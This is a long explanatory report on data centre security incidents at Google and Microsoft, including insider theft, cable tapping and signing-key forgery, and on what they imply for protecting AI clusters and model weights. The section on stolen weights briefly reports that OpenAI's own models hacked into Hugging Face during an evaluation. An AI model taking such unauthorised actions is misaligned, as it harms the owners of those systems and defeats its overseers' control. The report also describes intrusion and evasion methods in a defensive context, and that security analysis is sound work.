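# Security incidents at data centres, the upgrades that followed, and the lessons for AI compute

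## What a data centre is made of, and what an AI cluster adds

A data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers and the electricity, cooling and network connections they need. Banks, hospitals, governments and most websites depend on data centres. At the end of 2025, the United States had 4,000 to 5,000 of them, and the European Union had more than 2,000, according to *Why data centers are high-value targets for cyber attacks*, an article by the international law firm A&O Shearman.

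Intruders have entered data centres over networks, insiders have carried data out of them, fires have destroyed them, and in March 2026 drones struck sites in the Middle East. Afterwards the operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the site, usually changes something such as a lock, a login rule or a backup, and sometimes the whole design. The questions for this report are whether those changes fixed the failures and whether they would also protect an AI cluster, in which fast networks link thousands of AI chips so that they can train or run one model. Such a cluster sits in much the same kind of building as a bank's servers, so many of the changes would work there too, but some would not. For example, backups are the standard remedy for ransomware, but they don't help a company whose model someone has copied.

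### The layers of a site

The outermost layer is the perimeter and the doors, which have fences, cameras, guards, badge readers and fingerprint or face checks. Some sites now use robot guard dogs (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026). Network defences can't stop an intruder who gets past this layer from pulling out a drive or plugging in a device.

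The facility systems are power, cooling, fire suppression and door access, along with the computers that control them. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at FTI Consulting, told Bloomberg Government that people tend to overlook this equipment, although an attacker who controlled it could shut down every computer in the building. Tampering with the cooling could also overheat the chips. Because a facility computer controls the door locks, a network intruder may also be able to unlock the perimeter doors.

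The servers stand in racks in the halls. Most contain a management controller, a small separate computer through which staff can control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that this is dangerous because the controller works independently of the server's operating system. The controller can change the start-up settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into a component. Malicious firmware can survive when staff reinstall the operating system or even replace the disk, so wiping an infected server may not remove the intruder.

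The layout of the networks connecting all of this determines how far an intruder can travel. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones: one where outside users and data come in, one for computing, one for storage, and one from which administrators run the rest. The management controllers have their own network, which leads to the administrators' zone. If an attacker can cross from the public zone to that network, the other divisions offer little protection.

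Administrators' accounts are also a layer of a data centre, though not a physical one. Administrators can create users, copy disks and switch off logs. Most systems cannot distinguish an administrator from someone who signs in with that administrator's stolen password. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data centre professionals, more than half of the respondents named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest risk to their infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government.

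The customers' software and data are the innermost layer. Encryption can protect stored data even if the outer layers fail, but ordinary servers must decrypt data to process it, and whoever controls the server can then read it.

### Who guards each layer

Who is responsible for each part of a data centre depends on the arrangement. In colocation, customers place their own servers in an operator's building. In a cloud, customers rent computing from an operator that also owns the servers. A company may also build and run its own site. The usual division of responsibility is as follows, though contracts vary.

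| Layer | Colocation | Cloud | Company's own building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter and doors | Operator; the customer may lock its own cage | Operator | The company |
| Facility systems | Operator | Operator | The company |
| Servers and management controllers | Customer | Operator | The company |
| Networks | Operator as far as the cage, customer within it | Operator for the equipment, customer for the settings of its rented network | The company |
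| Administrators' accounts | Each for its own staff | Each for its own staff | The company |
| Software and data | Customer | Customer, for what it installs and stores | The company |

Security tends to fail where one party assumes that another is responsible for it. A&O Shearman report that data centre operators, when asked about cybersecurity, often talk about the tenant's responsibility. The firm argues that no lease can pass responsibility for the resilience of power, cooling and building controls to a tenant, who has no means of securing them. Companies that service the buildings also set limits on their responsibility. "We build the road," the chief executive of Salute told Bloomberg Government, adding that his industry does not control the traffic. Salute works for 80 per cent of the world's data centre operators, so even a company's own data centre often has many staff from other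 companies working in it.

The European Union's NIS2 rules can require data centre operators and cloud companies to manage risks and report incidents. As of April 2026, the US administration had shown no sign of wanting security requirements specific to data centres, so the large technology companies that own many of the sites mostly set the standard themselves.

The division between owner and user matters for AI clusters because the company that trained the model often does not run the site. In the list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the Abilene site in Texas that OpenAI uses. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, which shares it with Cursor and with Anthropic, a direct competitor. Meta, by contrast, both owns and uses its Prometheus site. Guo and Tomlinson describe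 a three-way trust problem in shared facilities, in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the operator has to protect its machines from code that either of them might bring in.

### Theft, sabotage and loss of service

An attack on a data centre can cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for AI sites that states would attack, is meant to protect all three.

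Theft means taking or copying data, as when the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. Sabotage means corrupting or destroying data or machines. The NotPetya malware, for example, wiped computers at many organisations, and RAND (2024), a US research organisation, puts the cost at more than $10 billion. Loss of service means that the computers stop doing their work, as in the temporary outages caused by the drones that hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026.

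The three are worth keeping separate because a remedy for one can make another worse. Keeping extra copies in other places is the best protection against fire, but it also gives thieves more targets. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways thieves get around a well-defended original. Copying also leaves the owner's data in place, so the theft may go unnoticed for years, whereas an outage is noticed within seconds.

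### What an AI cluster adds

The most visible difference is how much value an AI cluster concentrates in one place. Epoch AI estimate that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, can supply 1,246 megawatts to its computers, not counting the power used for cooling. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares this with the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2's chips have the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit. The record in August 2024 was about 80,000, and Epoch AI estimate that it has doubled every seven months since. These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five of the power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

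Costs are harder to establish, but Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site reporting on Epoch's May 2026 data, gives $35 billion for New Carlisle at 1.1 gigawatts, or roughly $32 million per megawatt. A cloud company can run a bank's website in several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networking, and shift the work when one fails. But only a handful of sites in the world could take over a training run that filled New Carlisle. Operators can also divide these facilities among many smaller jobs.

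The second thing an AI cluster adds is the need for its chips to work in sync. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In the common method, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, then the groups exchange results so that they all start the next step from the same weights. One stalled machine can keep the others waiting. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed server among thousands can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which the run can restart.

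An attacker can therefore stop a run without destroying much. Where faults occur every day, staff may also mistake a deliberate fault for an accident, particularly since defective chips already produce wrong results without an error message. Researchers have shown that an attack on a graphics chip's memory can badly reduce the accuracy of the model running on it. Each checkpoint saved to protect the run against failure is also another copy of the weights to guard.

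Those weights are the third addition. Public estimates in 2024 put the weights of a leading model at a few terabytes at most, and RAND expected that size to grow substantially. RAND thinks the size helps defenders, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. That help is limited, because a terabyte fits on a hand-sized drive and takes about thirteen minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre.

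Nearly everything the developer paid for went into that file, including the data, the chip time and the accumulated training techniques. A leading closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A thief doesn't have to spend that money. As RAND point out, someone who holds the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and a knowledge of its structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief can then remove the safeguards and use the model unmonitored. A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank can cancel stolen card numbers.

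This concentration at least means that the file of weights can be kept in a few places with restricted access. The know-how behind a model is harder to contain because it is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away.

How small that number can be depends on whether the cluster is training a model or running a finished one to answer requests, which is called inference. A training run lasts weeks or months, reads its data in large batches and writes checkpoints often, and relatively few people need to touch it. The main threats are interruption, tampering that spoils the result, and theft of the checkpoints. For inference, the operator loads copies of the weights onto many chips, often at several sites, and a gateway passes in a stream of requests from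 the public. RAND observes that this constant connection makes isolation difficult, at least for a company that sells access to its model. An attacker can also do damage without breaking in, by flooding the service with requests that take a lot of computation to answer.

### The five security levels

Much of the field compares defences using a scale that RAND proposed for protecting model weights. The scale rates each system by the strongest attacker it could be expected to stop.

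- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyists and hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber institutions, which the top states can mount more than a hundred times a year.
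- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by those institutions, the handful that the most capable states put first.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 is larger than it looks, because SL2 doesn't account for insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level. For SL5, the highest level, Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, which would require many measures, including a network cut off from the outside world. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper two. Some thought SL3 measures were sufficient against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

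RAND wrote the scale to address the theft of weights and left out integrity and availability. This gap matters for the history of data centre incidents, because a site could score well and still be destroyed by fire.

Outsiders can mostly only guess where companies stand on the scale. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers have committed to withstanding crime syndicates and insiders, which amounts to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate, since the companies do not publish the information, that most leading laboratories were between a nearly complete SL2 and a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

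### The public record on stolen weights

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to Bengio and colleagues. RAND had written a year and a half earlier that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had leaked beyond recall. The two claims are compatible because those leaks began with weights the developers had shared, and nobody had to break into a data centre. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and a copy soon appeared online. In early 2024, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model from the French company Mistral.

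Several incidents in 2026 came close to theft of model weights. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its own models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository where developers store and share AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Most of the weights stored there are already public. In another case, outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission while it was available only to selected companies. According to TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, a secondhand account of Bloomberg's reporting, they guessed the model's online location with help from data exposed in a breach at a supplier and from one member's access as a contractor. This let them use the model but did not give them its weights.

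The largest known campaign took no files either. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published a warning with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA about distillation, in which someone puts many questions to a model and trains a cheaper one on the answers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reported that these Chinese companies had drawn billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought it likely that the Chinese government knew. Better storage security would not have stopped the campaign, because distillation imitates a model using answers obtained through its normal interface.

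None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, but such a theft could have happened without becoming public. Most US state breach-reporting laws cover personal data, not model weights, so they might not require a victim to disclose the theft. The victim might also not know about it, since skilled intruders usually go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

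## Google: an intrusion, tapped cables and an insider

Google broke with this secrecy in January 2010, when it disclosed in a post on its official blog, *A new approach to China* (2010), that attackers in China had broken into its corporate infrastructure and stolen intellectual property. Over the next fourteen years it learned that intelligence agencies had tapped the cables between its data centres and that one of its own engineers had copied the designs of its AI supercomputers. The changes Google made in response to each incident did little to protect it against the next.

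### Operation Aurora

Google detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and found that the same campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora, had hit at least twenty other large companies. In April 2010, the New York Times reported that the stolen property included source code for the system people use to sign in to Google's services.

According to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*, Google had evidence that a primary goal of the attack was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but it believed the attackers had failed. It also discovered that outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of human rights advocates in the United States, China and Europe. This access did not come through a breach at Google, so changes to the company's own network would not have prevented it.

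The theft of intellectual property, by contrast, pointed to a weakness in how Google, like most companies, had arranged its network. A firewall formed a perimeter between the office network and the internet, and the applications inside largely trusted anyone already there. Staff working elsewhere connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which in effect made their laptops part of the office network. Google built a scheme to replace this arrangement, and Ward and Beyer describe it in a 2014 paper, *BeyondCorp*. They explain that an attacker who breaches such a perimeter has relatively easy access to the company's privileged internal network, and that the perimeter was becoming harder to enforce as companies adopted mobile devices and cloud services.

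*A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page that introduces Google's BeyondCorp, traces it to Aurora. After the attack, Google began an internal project to rethink how employees and their devices reach the company's applications. BeyondCorp, the result, is a well-known example of zero-trust access, in which users aren't trusted just because they are on the office network.

### How BeyondCorp judges a request

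Google (2019) lists three principles. The network a person connects from does not determine which services they can reach. Access depends on the information Google has about the person and the device. Every request needs authentication (proof of identity), authorisation (permission) and encryption, whereas older systems often checked only the first request of a session.

Suppose an engineer in a café wants to open an internal tool for reviewing code. In outline, the request passes through these steps:

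1. **Arrival.** The request goes to an access proxy, a server that stands between the internet and the internal applications. A request from a desk at headquarters takes the same route.
2. **Device.** The proxy asks the laptop for its certificate, a cryptographic credential that Google installs on the machines it manages. The certificate leads to an entry in an inventory, which shows whether the laptop is still in good standing and has its security updates.
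3. **User.** The proxy sends the engineer to a sign-in page, which asks for a password and a second proof, such as a hardware key. The sign-in system then issues a token, a signed digital pass that the proxy can check.
4. **Policy.** Software called an access control engine compares the user and the device with the rule for that application. The code tool might admit any engineer with an up-to-date company laptop, while a payroll system might admit only a few finance staff.
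5. **Decision.** If every test succeeds, the proxy forwards the request to the application over an encrypted connection. If one fails, it refuses. The next request goes through the checks again.

Because the checks repeat, Google can quickly restrict a device's access. If an engineer reports a stolen laptop, staff can change its entry in the inventory and the proxy will refuse its next request. A laptop that misses an important update can lose access to sensitive applications until someone installs the update.

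BeyondCorp addresses much of the weakness that Aurora exposed. Being on the office network gives an intruder almost no extra access, and a stolen password is not enough without an approved device. But an intruder who takes control of an approved laptop while its owner is signed in can still send requests in the owner's name, though only for what that employee may open. BeyondCorp also depends on sign-in tokens, which an attacker can forge after stealing the key that signs them, as happened to Microsoft in 2023.

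In 2014, more than four years after the attack, Ward and Beyer wrote that Google was still removing its privileged network. Google had to move its staff to the new network in stages, deal with awkward exceptions and build tools to find out why the system had refused someone access, according to its *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*. Most employees now use BeyondCorp every day.

### The tapped cables

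BeyondCorp governs how people reach Google's applications but does not protect the data that Google's own computers send between buildings. On 30 October 2013, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had secretly broken into the main links connecting Google's and Yahoo's data centres around the world. According to *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers* (Baldor, 2013), the Post relied on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and interviews with officials.

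The NSA ran the operation, MUSCULAR, with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The Register's *NSA, UK hacked Yahoo! and Google data center interconnects* (2013) reported that the agencies tapped fibre-optic cables serving data centres outside the United States and collected 181,280,466 records in one month, including the contents of communications. Because they tapped the cables, they did not have to get past a guard or sign in to a Google computer. The records almost certainly included Americans' email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013).

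The links were open to this because Google regarded its own fibre as private, an assumption much like the one behind the office firewall. But a cable that runs for hundreds of kilometres passes through places no operator can guard. Google encrypted the connection between a user and the servers at the edge of its network. Those servers removed the encryption, and the data then travelled between Google's sites in readable form. Encrypting so much internal traffic would also have taken computing power, and the threat seemed remote. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) quoted a statement from Google's chief legal officer, who was "outraged" by the reports but still spoke of "our private fiber networks".

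The tap was also productive because large operators constantly copy data between sites, so that a mailbox survives if one building fails. Those copies of users' mail travelled over the cables the agencies had tapped.

Google was already working to encrypt the links between its data centres before the story broke. Eric Grosse, its vice-president for security engineering, announced in September 2013 that the company was racing to do so. The Post's report, republished in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), quoted his remark, "It's an arms race." Yahoo had not announced a similar plan at that point. In March 2014 Google said on its Gmail blog that it now encrypted every email moving between its data centres.

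Google took about six months from Grosse's announcement to finish the work for email, far less than BeyondCorp took. One likely reason is that Google controlled the equipment at both ends of each cable, and its employees did not have to change how they worked. Encryption also directly addressed the tapping. An agency that taps an encrypted cable can see how much data is moving and when, but it cannot read the data without the keys, a way into one of the sites or a flaw in the encryption.

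### The encryption itself comes into question

In December 2026, two AI companies announced that they had found flaws of this last kind. Encryption on a link between data centres usually works in two stages. The two ends first agree on a secret key using public-key cryptography, which lets them do so even when someone is listening. They then use that key to encrypt the data with a faster cipher. The first stage is secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve.

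Cryptographers have long expected that a large enough quantum computer would solve the mathematical problems behind the most common public-key methods, so NIST has published post-quantum standards that rest on different problems. The usual reason for adopting them before such a computer exists is that a spy, such as an agency with a tap like MUSCULAR's, could record encrypted traffic now and read it later.

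AI is now another reason to hurry. In a joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the mathematics of these methods is at fault, operators have to replace the method rather than correct a software error. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

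Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Three days before, eight companies, including the large cloud operators Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, backed the US government's call for a faster switch, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

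The companies did not name the weak methods or publish how they found them. That keeps the information from attackers, but operators can't check whether a particular link is affected. The safest course is to assume that any link using the older public-key methods might be affected, and to switch the links that carry the most valuable data first. New encryption protects only data sent after the switch, not traffic that someone has already recorded.

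The discovery also makes it more important to secure the sites that hold the models, because anyone who stole the weights of a model that can find such flaws might be able to use it to find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

### The engineer who copied the designs

The insider was Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 of the company's confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

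The files described how to build and run an AI cluster. They covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, the machines that house them, and Google's systems built around graphics chips bought from another company. They also covered the network cards that move data quickly between machines and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights.

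Sources count the material differently. At a hearing in June 2026, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial focused on 105 of those documents, which prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

Within a month of the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI clusters. He did not tell Google about either company. In a document that Ding circulated that November, Zhisuan claimed "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform" and said it needed only to copy and improve the platform.

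### What Google's checks missed

Google had many of the controls that a security consultant would recommend, including guards, cameras, badge readers and two-factor sign-in. It identified each device before letting it onto the corporate network. Data loss prevention software, which checks for confidential material leaving a company, monitored certain transfers. Google also compared badge scans with the locations from which employees signed in, and an "Impossible Location Signal" alerted the security team when the two did not match.

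The data loss prevention system failed first. Ding copied the contents of documents into a note-taking application on his work laptop, saved the notes as new files and uploaded those. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying the material as Google's (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The system seems to have relied at least partly on labels that were lost in copying.

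Google logged employees' file transfers, so it had a record of Ding's uploads, but it did not search his history until the end of 2023, about nineteen months after the uploads began.

Google's badge records also falsely indicated that Ding was at his US office. While he was in China in early December 2023, another employee, at his request, scanned his badge at the office entrance on three days. The scans did not verify who was carrying the badge. The entrance camera had filmed the other employee, but Google reviewed the footage only after it had other grounds for suspicion.

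Google had a chance to find everything earlier that month. On 2 December Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a declaration that he had deleted all the non-public information in his possession, but the earlier files were still in his first account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the declaration.

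Ding resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Three days later Google learned that he had spoken at an investor conference there as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity only after learning of the talk. The search revealed the year of uploads, most of which the automatic checks had not exposed.

A central dispute at the trial was how widely Google had shared the documents. According to the indictment, Google restricted access to the trade secrets to employees whose work related to them. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice and that staff did not understand the labelling system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They concluded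 that Google had not taken the reasonable measures the law requires of a trade secret's owner.

The jury disagreed. But a company can meet the legal test and still have weak protection. If the defence's figure is even roughly right, Google was relying on a very large number of people to behave well.

### The verdict and Google's response

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts he faced by then, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found insufficient evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though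 Ding is appealing.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

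Prosecutors offered no evidence at the trial that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anybody, according to The Wire China, so Google may have lost less than the number of files suggests. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went undetected for more than a year and a half. A more careful thief, who would not have given a public talk as Ding did, might have been harder to detect.

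Google published a series of papers on BeyondCorp but has said much less about this case. After the verdict, its vice-president of regulatory affairs thanked the jury for "sending a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences", according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The statement didn't mention any changes to the company's controls, so outsiders can't judge whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that Ding used.

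### From Google's network to an AI cluster

The principle behind BeyondCorp applies to AI clusters with some adjustment. A connection from the administrators' network should not be enough to open the checkpoint store or reach the servers' management controllers. The system should also check who is connecting, from which machine, and whether that person's work requires access. This matters even more at a site like Colossus 2, where competitors share a building and a competitor's computer may be on the same local network.

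BeyondCorp needs this adjustment because it was designed for people opening applications. Sending every exchange between chips through a proxy would badly slow a training run. It is more practical to apply strict checks when people start jobs, change software or read stored weights, and to give each machine its own credentials so that an unknown machine cannot join the cluster.

The lesson of MUSCULAR applies almost unchanged to AI developers. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, according to its 2023 technical report on the model, and companies that serve a model to the public send copies of its weights to many sites. A tap on an unencrypted link could capture all the weights during one transfer, without leaving a trace in the developer's logs. Training traffic is also valuable, because someone with an early checkpoint and a complete recording of the updates that followed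 could in principle work out the later weights. Operators should therefore encrypt these links even when they own the fibre, and use post-quantum methods for the keys. An operator that controls both ends of a link can adopt those methods before the rest of the internet does.

Neither measure would have stopped Ding. He was an authorised user with a company laptop, and his job allowed him to read the documents, so a system like BeyondCorp would have given him access. Encryption between sites did not keep the files from him either, because Google's systems decrypted them for him as they would for any colleague.

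To guard against an employee like that, a company can let fewer people open each file and check the content and volume of outgoing data, however it is labelled. It can also search an employee's whole history as soon as one suspicious upload appears. Google had the logs to do this on 2 December 2023, and a search then would have found the earlier uploads before Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

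Model weights are easier to protect from insiders than the documents Ding took. Most researchers only need to run the model, which they can do through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, whereas the engineers who build a cluster have to read its designs.

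## Microsoft: a stolen signing key and stolen email

In May 2023 a hacking group began reading the email of senior American officials without their passwords. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and which investigators tie to the Chinese government, forged sign-in tokens with a Microsoft signing key. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents.

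### What a signing key does

Microsoft's email servers, like Google's access proxy, accept a token from a sign-in system instead of a password. The token contains the user's identity and an expiry time, and the browser sends it with each request.

The sign-in system signs each token so that the server can tell it from a forgery. It computes the signature with a private signing key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the token since it was signed, but creating a new signature requires the private key.

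This saves the email server from having to check every request with the sign-in system. It also lets anyone with a copy of the private key create a token in any user's name that the server will accept. Passwords and hardware keys don't prevent this, because the thief never visits the sign-in page. The Board called signing keys "the cryptographic equivalent of crown jewels" for a cloud company.

### How one key opened government mailboxes

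Microsoft had one sign-in system for consumers and another for businesses and governments, each with its own keys. Storm-0558 had a consumer key from 2016. That key should never have given access to a government mailbox, and by 2023 it should not have worked at all.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Its business system rotated (replaced) keys automatically, but staff still rotated the consumer keys by hand. After a major outage linked to one such rotation, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether, which avoided further outages but put confidentiality at risk. Microsoft had no alarm to alert the staff responsible to the age of the active keys.

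The key worked on government email because of a separate mistake. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. Each application then had to check whether a token's signature was genuine and which system had signed it. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company's software libraries did not make the second check automatically, but the developers of the email service assumed they did.

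With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, the service that hosts email for organisations. But it was selective, entering mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June.

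### The customer who noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion, which it could do only because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes. Its analysts had used the log to work out which applications normally opened mail, and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unusual one did. On 16 June 2023 the rule produced several alerts. It had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

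Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. It took ten days to realise that they were signing tokens with its own key. After Microsoft revoked the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the mailboxes, which suggested that the revocation had worked. Revoking the key also helped the investigators, because Microsoft's own systems no longer used it and any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders.

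Few, if any, other victims had bought the same log. The Commerce Department asked for records of past activity, but Microsoft had not collected detailed data for customers without the premium licence. Some individuals thought Microsoft's warnings were spam. Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned about the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

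### What Microsoft never established

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation. By this account, the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory. A software error had left the key in the snapshot, and staff had moved the snapshot to a debugging system on the office network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could open the snapshot.

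The group did break into the engineer's account. Microsoft believes that the group compromised the engineer's device at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought that company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its own network without noticing the compromise. It had no log of anyone taking the key, because it had not kept the records long enough, and it never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but corrected its public account only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key leaked through an operational error and that the group reached it through the engineer's account.

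A company that does not know how a key left its systems cannot be sure that later upgrades have closed the route. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

### The Board's verdict

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Rotating the key would have made it useless by 2023. Properly checking which system had signed each token would have kept the intruders out of government and business mail. Checking for tokens that Microsoft had not issued could have let the company discover the attack itself.

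The Board compared Microsoft's practices with those of its competitors, which makes its criticism harder to dismiss as hindsight, though it accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora in 2009, which had looked for sign-in code and for the places where companies kept their keys. After Aurora, Google began recording the tokens it issued in a database wherever it could, so that it could reject a forgery even if the signature was correct. It also automated key rotation where possible. Microsoft was still using a single key for all its consumer accounts, whereas Amazon uses keys that each authorise only a particular action and Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair.

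### Midnight Blizzard

Before the Board had finished, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into the company by a much simpler method. The US government attributes the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the group began password spraying (trying likely passwords on many accounts) in late November 2023. It got into an account in an old test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings. The account lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity), as TechTarget's *Microsoft* reported, and had permissions that led to corporate email.

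The intruders took messages from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff. At first they were looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024 and disclosed the intrusion a week later. At that point it had no evidence that they had reached source code. By March the intruders had used information from the stolen email to enter some source code repositories and internal systems, according to an update from Microsoft (2024).

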